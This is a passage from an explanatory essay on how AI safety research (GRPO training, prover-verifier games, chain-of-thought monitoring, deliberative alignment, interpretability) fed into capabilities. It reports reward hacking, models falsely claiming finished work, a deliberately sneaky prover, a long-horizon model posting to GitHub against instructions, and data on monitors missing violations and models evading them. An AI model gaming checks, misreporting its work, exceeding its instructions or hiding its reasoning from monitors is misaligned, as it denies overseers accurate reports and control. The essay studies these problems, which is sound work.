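min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β × KL

where ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio past a set limit in one update, and the KL term is the same kind of penalty for drifting from a reference model that RLHF uses.

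DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each problem. If four are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the other twelve earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves a fair number of problems some of the time.

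On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's score. A majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. R1-Zero's solutions also grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and surged after about 8,000 updates. This considerably weakens Lambert's argument, since a model can learn to stop and reconsider when it is rewarded only for its final answer.

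The finished model, R1, scored 79.8% on the same test, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek estimated that training both R1 models cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per GPU and excluding the cost of the base model.

Some of R1-Zero's behavior might have come from OpenAI models. DeepSeek admits that the web pages in V3's pretraining data included many answers written by those models. To test this, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to a small Qwen mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1 was released. That model reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The improvement is much smaller than R1-Zero's, but it could not have come from o1's answers.

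### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

DeepSeek knew process supervision well. Peiyi Wang, one of the two researchers it credits with showing that outcome rewards alone produce long reasoning, had earlier led Math-Shepherd, a project to replace OpenAI's expensive human labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains the method, in which a model finishes a solution many times from the same step and the step is scored by how often the model reaches the right answer. If six out of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. This is cheaper than human labelling, but much of the original safety argument is lost, because the scores reward any step that tends to lead to correct answers, whether or not it would make sense to a human labeller.

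DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave three reasons for dropping them. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model trained against a process reward model inevitably learns to hack it, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model, which takes more computation and complicates the rest of training.

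DeepSeek still thought such models were good at ranking finished answers, the use OpenAI had tested in 2023, but argued that they added too little during large-scale training to justify the extra computation. It published no figures to support this and warned that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable. Other groups have continued to use it. *MM-PRM*, published four months after R1, applied automatic step labels to mathematics problems with images.

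R1 shows that step rewards were not necessary for a near-frontier reasoning model, though OpenAI may have used them for o1. If they helped OpenAI build such a model first, R1's arrival four months later suggests that the lead they provided was short. This comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek could see from o1 that long reasoning worked, and might have worked on something else without that example. But DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and it saw substantial gains only with larger models. Stronger base models were becoming available to many developers at about the same time, and several groups had already tried the old idea of rewarding correct answers on language models. Step rewards themselves probably sped up progress by between zero and a few months.

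MathGen may have mattered more because it let a group of researchers spend two years on mathematical reasoning before the subject was commercially important. Because the project's main purpose was to improve reasoning, most of that effect does not count as spillover from safety research.

### What R1 still owed to RLHF

R1-Zero was good at competition problems, but it was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. It scored 53.6 on ArenaHard, a test in which another model compares answers to difficult user requests, while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, scored 85.5.

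DeepSeek fixed this with methods that came largely from RLHF. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then trained it with answer checks, and then fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning. The last round of reinforcement learning added two reward models, one for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared, and one for safety, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. This round raised R1's ArenaHard score from 75.6 to 92.3, but its AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. As in GPT-4's exam results, training on preferences mostly changed how useful the model was.

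DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of that round's 1,700 updates. With more of these updates, the model learned to raise its score from the helpfulness reward model while its programming got worse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, explains that preference rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

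DeepSeek used no preference data to train R1-Zero, but it used the same basic loop as RLHF, with answer checks in place of the reward model. By 2024 every large developer had the systems to run that loop for its chatbots. R1 therefore benefited from the same safety research as ChatGPT's successors, and counting that contribution again for reasoning models would exaggerate the total.

### The price of a readable answer

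Lightman and colleagues hoped that the better-performing method would also be the easier one for people to follow. A later OpenAI experiment showed that accuracy and readability could conflict. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-4-class model on grade-school problems and rewarded only correct answers, much as DeepSeek later did with R1-Zero. Accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors with these solutions as with those the model wrote before the training.

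The proposed remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller verifier, pretrained with about a thousandth of the computation. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover to convince the verifier, rewarding it for correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The best of the incorrect solutions went into the next round's training data so that the same trick would not work again.

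In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as three-year-old Aliya, so the father is 45. In an early round, the sneaky prover wrote that five times nine is 36. Two rounds later, it made a mistake that a hurried reader could easily miss. It multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, then did the remaining arithmetic correctly and got 75 for the father's age.

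Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. The prover's solutions stayed about as easy for the contractors to judge as before training, even though the researchers had trained it to convince a small model, not people. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training that rewarded correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a legibility tax.

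The size of the tax is uncertain. The experiment covered a single set of easy problems, and the researchers suggested that a developer could avoid some of the tax by letting one model reason without having to be readable and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. R1's development supports a lower estimate. After DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on readable reasoning, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. Further training on correct answers raised the score to 74.0%, and the final model slightly beat R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributed the temporary loss to the small number of fine-tuning examples. It also gave R1 a small reward for keeping to one language because users preferred the result, although this slightly reduced performance.

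DeepSeek said it made the reasoning readable mainly for commercial reasons. A company will therefore work to make reasoning somewhat legible even if safety arguments don't persuade it. But customers want a pleasant explanation, which may not match the reasoning that produced the answer, and people who monitor reasoning for misconduct need the original.

### Reports of a "universal verifier"

Answer checks work only on tasks where a correct answer can be reliably recognized automatically. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct. For tasks like writing, it used human-made examples and only a few hundred reinforcement learning updates, because a model that trains for longer against an unreliable judge learns to exploit the judge. A verifier that was hard to fool and worked on any task would remove this limit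 and be very valuable commercially.

In the summer of 2025, press reports said that OpenAI had built a "universal verifier" and used it in developing GPT-5. They described a model that looks things up in various sources to check and grade another model's answers. If that is accurate, the universal verifier is close to the AI raters that Anthropic introduced in 2022, with better tools and more computation. The difficult part is keeping models from exploiting the verifier, and the reports did not explain how OpenAI did this.

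No first-hand account links this verifier to the prover–verifier games, which came from the Games team within Superalignment, the group OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people and dissolved in May 2024. If the same method ended up in GPT-5, that would be a striking case of spillover, but the two methods seem to differ in important ways. Kirchner and colleagues needed problems with known answers to train their verifier, and they made it much weaker than the prover. The reported universal verifier is for tasks without an answer key and has more information than the model it grades.

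The best first-hand evidence on OpenAI's work in this area comes from the team behind its gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei said the early sign of success had been progress on tasks that are hard to verify, whereas much of the earlier reinforcement learning had depended on checkable rewards. Noam Brown said Wei had been working on the technique for some time and many people at OpenAI had been sceptical of it. They described the method as general and said they had used it, or planned to use it, in other systems, but they did not explain how proofs were judged during training. For the competition, they hired former medallists to check the results, with three checking each proof.

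Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that the model worked for hours without external aids, so it did not rely on a formal proof checker. Lightman said in 2023 that process supervision suited proofs because people can check each step even when there is no final answer to compare. OpenAI may therefore have returned to step-by-step grading when training models for proofs, but the team's public statements neither confirm nor rule it out.

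The Olympiad proofs also had a legibility problem. Wei called their style "a little atrocious" and said the team had not tried very hard to make them readable. Brown said that ChatGPT could rewrite them clearly without introducing errors, an approach much like the two-model solution that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. The team published the originals anyway, for transparency.

By 2026, developers were training models on many tasks without checkable answers, mostly using rubrics, which models could still learn to exploit. A verifier trained against a deliberately deceptive opponent might be more reliable, and a company could want one for its products whether or not it cared about supervising smarter AI. Kirchner and colleagues showed that such training helps on school arithmetic, where the answers are known, but left open how to do it on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

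## Monitoring what reasoning models think

Reasoning models gave safety researchers a new source of evidence, because a model about to exploit a faulty check often writes down its plan first. This evidence was a by-product of capabilities research. As Pachocki wrote, advances in reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible.

Monitoring can speed up capabilities or sales by showing developers which training tasks are broken and by making companies willing to give agents more freedom. Deliberative alignment, a related safety method, uses written reasoning to reduce needless refusals.

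### How a monitor works

The monitor is usually another language model. A developer gives it a description of the misconduct to look for and a record of an agent's actions and reasoning. If the monitor flags the record, a person can review it, or the system can stop the agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers now typically have one frontier agent review another in this way.

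In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early experiment in which GPT-4o monitored a stronger reasoning model during training on programming tasks. The stronger model had found two ways to pass without doing the work, one of which was to end the program before all the tests had run. GPT-4o caught about 95% of these cases when it could read the reasoning and about 60% when it had only the actions.

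*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that gets 90% of the bad cases and 80% of the innocent ones right scores 0.72. One that flags everything would catch all misconduct but be useless, and it scores 0. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

Written reasoning is still an incomplete record. When Anthropic gave models hints that changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, also describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model. It missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases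 or explain the result, so it may be peculiar to that test, but a plausible explanation can evidently mislead a monitor too.

### Repairing faulty training tasks

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward, including cheating. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task. One attempt solves the problem, and three end the program before the tests run. If all four earn full reward, GRPO reinforces them equally, so three quarters of the positive reinforcement goes to cheating. Once the developer closes the loophole, only the real solution earns a reward and its advantage more than doubles, so the model learns more about programming from the same amount of computation.

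Punishing the cheating while leaving the loophole open is riskier. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that models sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that faulty rewards can themselves make reasoning harder to monitor, so a developer who puts off fixing one fault may have more trouble finding the next.

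Developers act on what they find. OpenAI tracks misalignment flags throughout reinforcement learning and, according to *How we measure alignment*, uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after researchers found unwanted behaviour. A later internal review flagged problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including opportunities to cheat and badly configured tasks, according to an Axios investigation summarised by the Romanian news site HotNews.ro in *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*. Faults on that scale waste a lot of expensive training, regardless of their effect on safety.

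The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on improvement. OpenAI's earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have finished work it had not done. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. The table shows how often each model's answers were deceptive.

| Situation | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
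| Programming task with an obstacle the model cannot remove | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |
| Conversations typical of ChatGPT use, as flagged by a monitor reading the reasoning | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The first three situations closely resemble the training tasks, and their rates fell by factors of roughly 3 to 10. In typical conversations the rate fell by a factor of 2.3, which is probably a better guide to what customers noticed. On OpenAI's test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If deception is rarer in ordinary use than in the test set, a larger share of its flags would be false alarms.

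Developers made similar claims about other releases. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, it said the new models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks susceptible to them. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra raised about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. That comparison is harder to interpret because Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor, so Astra may raise fewer flags for the same behavior.

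An outside test suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Models from several other developers, including Google DeepMind and Moonshot, had rates of 10% or more. But models have not become steadily more honest about unfinished work. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

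These gains are hard to credit to safety staff in particular. OpenAI did not name the team that found o3's faults, and Axios attributed Anthropic's discovery to unspecified researchers. Baker's co-authors included both safety researchers and Pachocki, who oversees all of OpenAI's research. Customers were also bound to complain about a programming agent that reported success on work it had not done. Reading the agent's notes is an obvious way to find out why, and using a model to read thousands of them requires no safety motive. Product teams would probably have started doing so within months, so the monitoring research seems to have given developers a useful but brief head start in improving training tasks.

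### Fewer needless refusals

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 as the method it had used to make its o-series reasoning models follow safety rules. Earlier models had to infer the rules from examples of good and bad answers. Deliberative alignment teaches models the text of the rules and how to reason about them.

The developer first gives a model a request and the relevant rules, and has it write out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which can also see the rules, picks the best results. The developer then removes the rules from the requests and fine-tunes the model on the selected examples, so that it learns to recall the rules. Next, during reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules scores the answers. OpenAI hid the reasoning from this judge to avoid teaching the model to write reasoning that merely looks good. Like Constitutional AI, the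 method needs no human-written answers.

If someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, a model trained on refusals may decline because the question could be about making poison gas, while a model that reasons about the rules can recognise an ordinary request for safety information and answer it.

When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it reported that the model answered difficult harmful requests safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. On XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, o1-preview failed to answer 2.4%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-4o. The difference was smaller on OpenAI's own set of harmless borderline requests, where o1-preview failed to answer 7% and GPT-4o only 9%. Refusal training usually improves one of these measures at the expense of the other, so a gain on both is an advance. Deliberative alignment explains only part of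 it, since o1-preview was also better at reasoning in general.

OpenAI went further in this direction with GPT-5. Its "safe-completions" training judges whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request looks suspicious, and rewards the model for being as helpful as the rules allow. A question about biology might therefore get a general answer without laboratory details. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer and substantially more helpful overall than o3, both in production comparisons and in controlled experiments.

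This is a negative alignment tax, and it makes existing abilities easier to use without adding to them. Its commercial effect is probably modest. Before the change, GPT-4o already answered more than 90% of the harmless questions in tests designed to provoke refusals, and ordinary users ask such questions less often. Product teams also had good reason to reduce refusals. Safety researchers may have given OpenAI a better method when reasoning models made it possible, but nobody has shown that it attracted additional customers.

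### Letting agents work for longer

A company may hesitate to let an agent work alone for days if nobody can tell what it is doing. A monitor that eases this concern can lead the company to use existing capabilities sooner. This earlier use could matter more than better training tasks, especially when the agent works on AI research.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the clearest documented case. The company had built a general-purpose model to work unattended for very long periods, and the model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. During limited internal use, it also went beyond its instructions. For example, it published some results on the software site GitHub after being told to post them only to the company's Slack. OpenAI paused access to the model.

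OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better on long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the session as a whole instead of single actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

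OpenAI gives monitoring as part of its reason for restoring access, but it changed the model's training at the same time. It also does not say whether the monitor reads the chain of thought, although it quotes the model's reasoning as evidence about one of the incidents. So the case shows that safety work in general made it possible to use a more autonomous agent, but it shows less about chain-of-thought monitoring by itself.

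A second decision came in November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's risk framework. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI took steps to increase monitoring and check alignment, but he doubts they would be enough when they mattered most. OpenAI described the safeguards as its strongest yet.

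Monitoring sped up these deployments if OpenAI would otherwise have held the models back. If commercial pressure would have led the company to deploy them anyway, monitoring made the deployments safer but no earlier. OpenAI's willingness to pause in 2026 suggests that it would have held them back, but it also released GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors, which suggests the opposite.

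OpenAI's researchers describe monitoring as a condition for going ahead with training or using a model. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, call it a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. Pachocki expected a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back general AI progress. If he is right, improving monitoring will also speed up capabilities, and the effect will grow as companies rely on monitoring for riskier decisions.

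### What readable reasoning costs

Monitoring can also slow a developer down, because the model's reasoning has to stay informative. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked developers to weigh how their training and design decisions affect monitorability.

Developers leave a training signal unused to keep reasoning monitorable. OpenAI tries not to grade a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, since a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see. It hid o1-preview's reasoning from users largely so that nobody would have to train the model to make its reasoning presentable. OpenAI gave up little by doing this, because hiding the reasoning also made it harder for rivals to train their own models on it. But the rule against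 grading reasoning is not easy to follow. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but kept the rule.

Making a model easier to monitor can also require more computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but the longer reasoning adds computation to every request. This is an ordinary alignment tax, which a company serving millions of users has a strong incentive to avoid.

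The biggest sacrifice a developer could make for monitorability would be to give up a better design. GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it runs information through some of its layers more than once before writing each word. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a model with 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, while needing less memory. Such a model can also do more of its reasoning between written words, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Pachocki replied to critics that the computation behind each word in Astra was at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4. Three safety researchers who had left OpenAI urged frontier companies not to adopt anything that further reduces monitorability while they rely on it for safety. OpenAI had already accepted this reduction in safety in exchange for a more capable and efficient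 model.

A company that avoided such designs would still face the same problem, but it would develop more slowly. Wang and colleagues found that models can do more without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and pretraining is designed to lower it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this relationship. Wang's team also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. They called both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expected monitoring to become harder as models improve.

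The change in 2026 was fast. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still described the model as having little control over its reasoning. In tests on reasoning of about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any steps. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached about 6 minutes. AISI also found recent models better than earlier ones at getting past monitors. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that some properties that make monitoring possible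 were weakening faster than they had expected.

Developers have therefore accepted the small sacrifices that readable reasoning requires more readily than the large ones, and the concern for monitorability has probably slowed capabilities very little so far. Some of the lost monitorability may be recoverable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor's verdict as the reward. It improved monitorability in all three of the deliberately degraded models tested. If it also works on near-frontier models, a company could keep a more efficient design and improve its monitorability with some additional training. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity, which would not depend on what the model writes.

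## Interpretability tools in model design, training and products

Monitors that read internal activity come from interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Many people work on it for safety reasons, because a developer who doesn't know why a model behaves as it does can't easily rule out dangerous behaviour later. But an engineer who knew what each part of a model did could also use that knowledge to build a better one.

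In *Request*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Nate Soares asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities. Commenters argued about whether interpretability research had ever advanced them. One wrote that successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools, and that debugging tools are known to speed up capabilities. Dan Hendrycks, co-author of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, who posts as Dan H, asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that interpretability research had decisively influenced. He wrote that the field's track record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". Another commenter offered Hyena as an example, a language model design that drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads.

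### A circuit that continues patterns

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, and its attention heads are components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes pairs of heads that work together to repeat a pattern. If token A came just before token B earlier in the text, the pair makes the model more likely to predict B the next time A appears.

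Suppose the landlord's letter begins with the name Edith Marlow, and each name is one token. When the model processes "Marlow", a head in an early layer records at that position that the previous token was "Edith". When "Edith" appears again several paragraphs later, a head in a later layer, the induction head, uses that record to locate "Marlow" and make it a more likely next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so the model can complete a name that wasn't in its training data. Models with only one layer can't do this, because the second head needs the first head's output.

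Olsson and colleagues suspected that similar heads, working with looser matches, were responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has read so far. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, most of the ability appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at the same time as induction heads formed. When the team changed the design so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the timing of the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. Disabling individual heads gave strong causal evidence in small models with only attention layers, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

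The team gave safety as its motive. It hoped that understanding a model's internal structures would help people fix current problems and anticipate later ones. It also noted that in-context learning makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after a long text.

### Testing rivals to the transformer

Attention requires a lot of computation on long texts because every token can attend to every earlier one. The computation grows with the square of the length, so going from 2,000 tokens to 64,000 multiplies it by 1,024. If it grew in proportion to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the length, it would rise only about 47-fold.

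State-space models achieve this by carrying a running summary of the text, *x*, instead of looking back. They update the summary with each new input *u* and compute an output *y* from it:

*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

In 2022 these models were still clearly worse than transformers at predicting language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the research on induction heads to find out why. They tested small models on two artificial tasks. According to Olsson and colleagues, the ability to solve variants of these tasks explains most of a transformer's in-context learning. In the induction task, the model must recall the token that came after a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2".

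The existing state-space models did poorly. Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens across the text. They designed a new layer, H3, to provide both:

output = *Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformed copies of the input, ⊙ multiplies them element by element, and the two SSMs are state-space models. In the example, SSM_shift keeps the last few tokens available, so the layer still has "a" when "2" arrives. Because "2" follows "a", the first multiplication passes it to SSM_diag, which stores it. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication outputs the stored "2".

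The table shows how well two-layer versions of each design did on the tasks, and how well models with about 125 million parameters predicted ordinary web text, measured by perplexity (lower is better).

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
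| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap, which suggests that the two tasks measured something important. They were an imperfect guide to performance on real text, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but slightly better on real text.

Fu and colleagues also built a hybrid with two attention layers and H3 for the rest. Its perplexity was 19.6, one point better than the transformer's. But a hybrid of Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so nearly all the improvement came from mixing the two kinds of layer, and the design inspired by interpretability added only 0.2 points. The team scaled the H3 hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters, where it still beat transformers of the same size and generated text 2.4 times as fast. The speed came from the running summary, which older state-space models also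 had.

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) set out to remove attention completely. They extended the recall and induction tasks, which they credited to work on mechanistic interpretability, and used them to identify three properties of attention worth copying: its computation depends on the input, it doesn't need more parameters for longer texts, and it can connect any two tokens. Hyena reproduces these properties by alternating multiplications with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over all earlier tokens. With 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less computation in training. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the Hyena operation ran 100 times as fast as an optimised version of attention.

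Both papers measured gains in efficiency or performance and attributed them partly to interpretability. The credit is only partial because researchers were studying associative recall long before they discovered induction heads. *Zoology* (2023) uses the term "mechanistic design" for applying explanations of how models work to the design of new ones, but it traces research on associative recall back to 1969. Researchers had also been testing recurrent networks on a very similar task since 2014. Olsson and colleagues gave designers a reason to think that this test would matter for large language models.

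The test then spread because it took little compute. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) describes it as an efficient way to assess promising designs, and uses a harder version with several questions per text and a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens instead of 50. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) included this harder version among several small tasks for guiding the design of hybrids. But designers borrowed little else from interpretability. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) noted that comparisons of designs on such tasks had not yet used causal interventions, in which researchers change a model's internal activity to see what depends on it.

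Neither H3 nor Hyena is publicly known to have been used in a frontier model, although the leading companies reveal little about their designs. Poli and colleagues tested Hyena on language in models with fewer than a billion parameters, almost three years after GPT-3 was released with 175 billion. H3 may have had more influence through its successors. Tri Dao, one of its two lead authors, later developed the state-space model Mamba with Albert Gu, and Nvidia has combined Mamba layers with attention in its Nemotron models.

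Hendrycks's "pretty much zero" was therefore slightly too strong, but Hyena doesn't meet the challenge he set, because it was state of the art only among designs without full attention and interpretability was one of several influences on it. In another exchange, he said he couldn't name a state-of-the-art model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability research. Judging by H3 and Hyena, he was right about frontier models. Designers already had a version of the recall test and a strong reason to look for alternatives to attention that needed less compute, so Anthropic's work probably saved them months at most.

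### Choosing what a model learns

Designers used interpretability to decide what to build, but it could also guide what a model learns. The startup Goodfire aims to use it this way. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, set out the company's plan for "intentional design" in the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published on February 5, 2026, the day Goodfire announced a funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion.

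McGrath objects that developers work by guess and check, training a model, testing it, adjusting the data and training again without seeing what the model is learning. He would like to inspect what a model is about to learn from each example and keep only the part he wants.

His example is a text that does basic arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire analyses the training update with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can label. The update strengthens features for arithmetic and pirate speech, as well as unrelated ones such as encouraging language. If a user then writes "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", the developer could apply the arithmetic part of the update and leave out the rest.

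Deleting the pirate features from the update fails because the data still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns to represent it another way. McGrath's main principle is to avoid fighting the training process in this way. He says other algorithms can select what a model learns, but that Goodfire's current techniques handle only fairly simple behaviours.

The plan could improve capabilities as well as safety. A written comment contains much more information than a single score, so a model that could learn directly from comments might need far fewer examples. McGrath expects "a dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement for each unit of computation. If he is right, intentional design would be a major advance in capabilities. Goodfire also has a commercial tool, Silico, for developers to examine and adjust their own models.

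### Rewarding a model with its own internal signals

Goodfire's first demonstration dealt with hallucinations, the false statements a model makes up. Training a model not to make them is expensive because a person or another system has to check every claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used the fact that a model's internal activity often differs when it is making something up, even if its text sounds equally confident. The work was done on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model.

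1. **Collect examples.** Gemma wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history, from a set of about 20,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the factual claims and checked them by searching the web.
2. **Train probes to find errors.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. One probe learned to find where each claim begins and ends, and another to estimate the chance that Gemma had made the claim up.
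3. **Ask for a repair.** When the second probe rates a claim as probably false, the system asks Gemma, in a separate conversation, whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and to write the repair. The system does not alter Gemma's internal activity.
4. **Score the repair.** Two more probes, trained on Gemini's judgments of earlier repairs, estimate whether a retraction or a correction solved the problem. The system multiplies their score by ratings for readability and relevance, which the original Gemma provides in text.
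5. **Reinforce good repairs.** The product is the reward in 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

The reward is the product of the three scores, so a true but garbled correction gets a low reward. For example, if the probe gives a correction 0.8 and Gemma rates it 0.5 for readability and 1.0 for relevance, the reward is 0.4.

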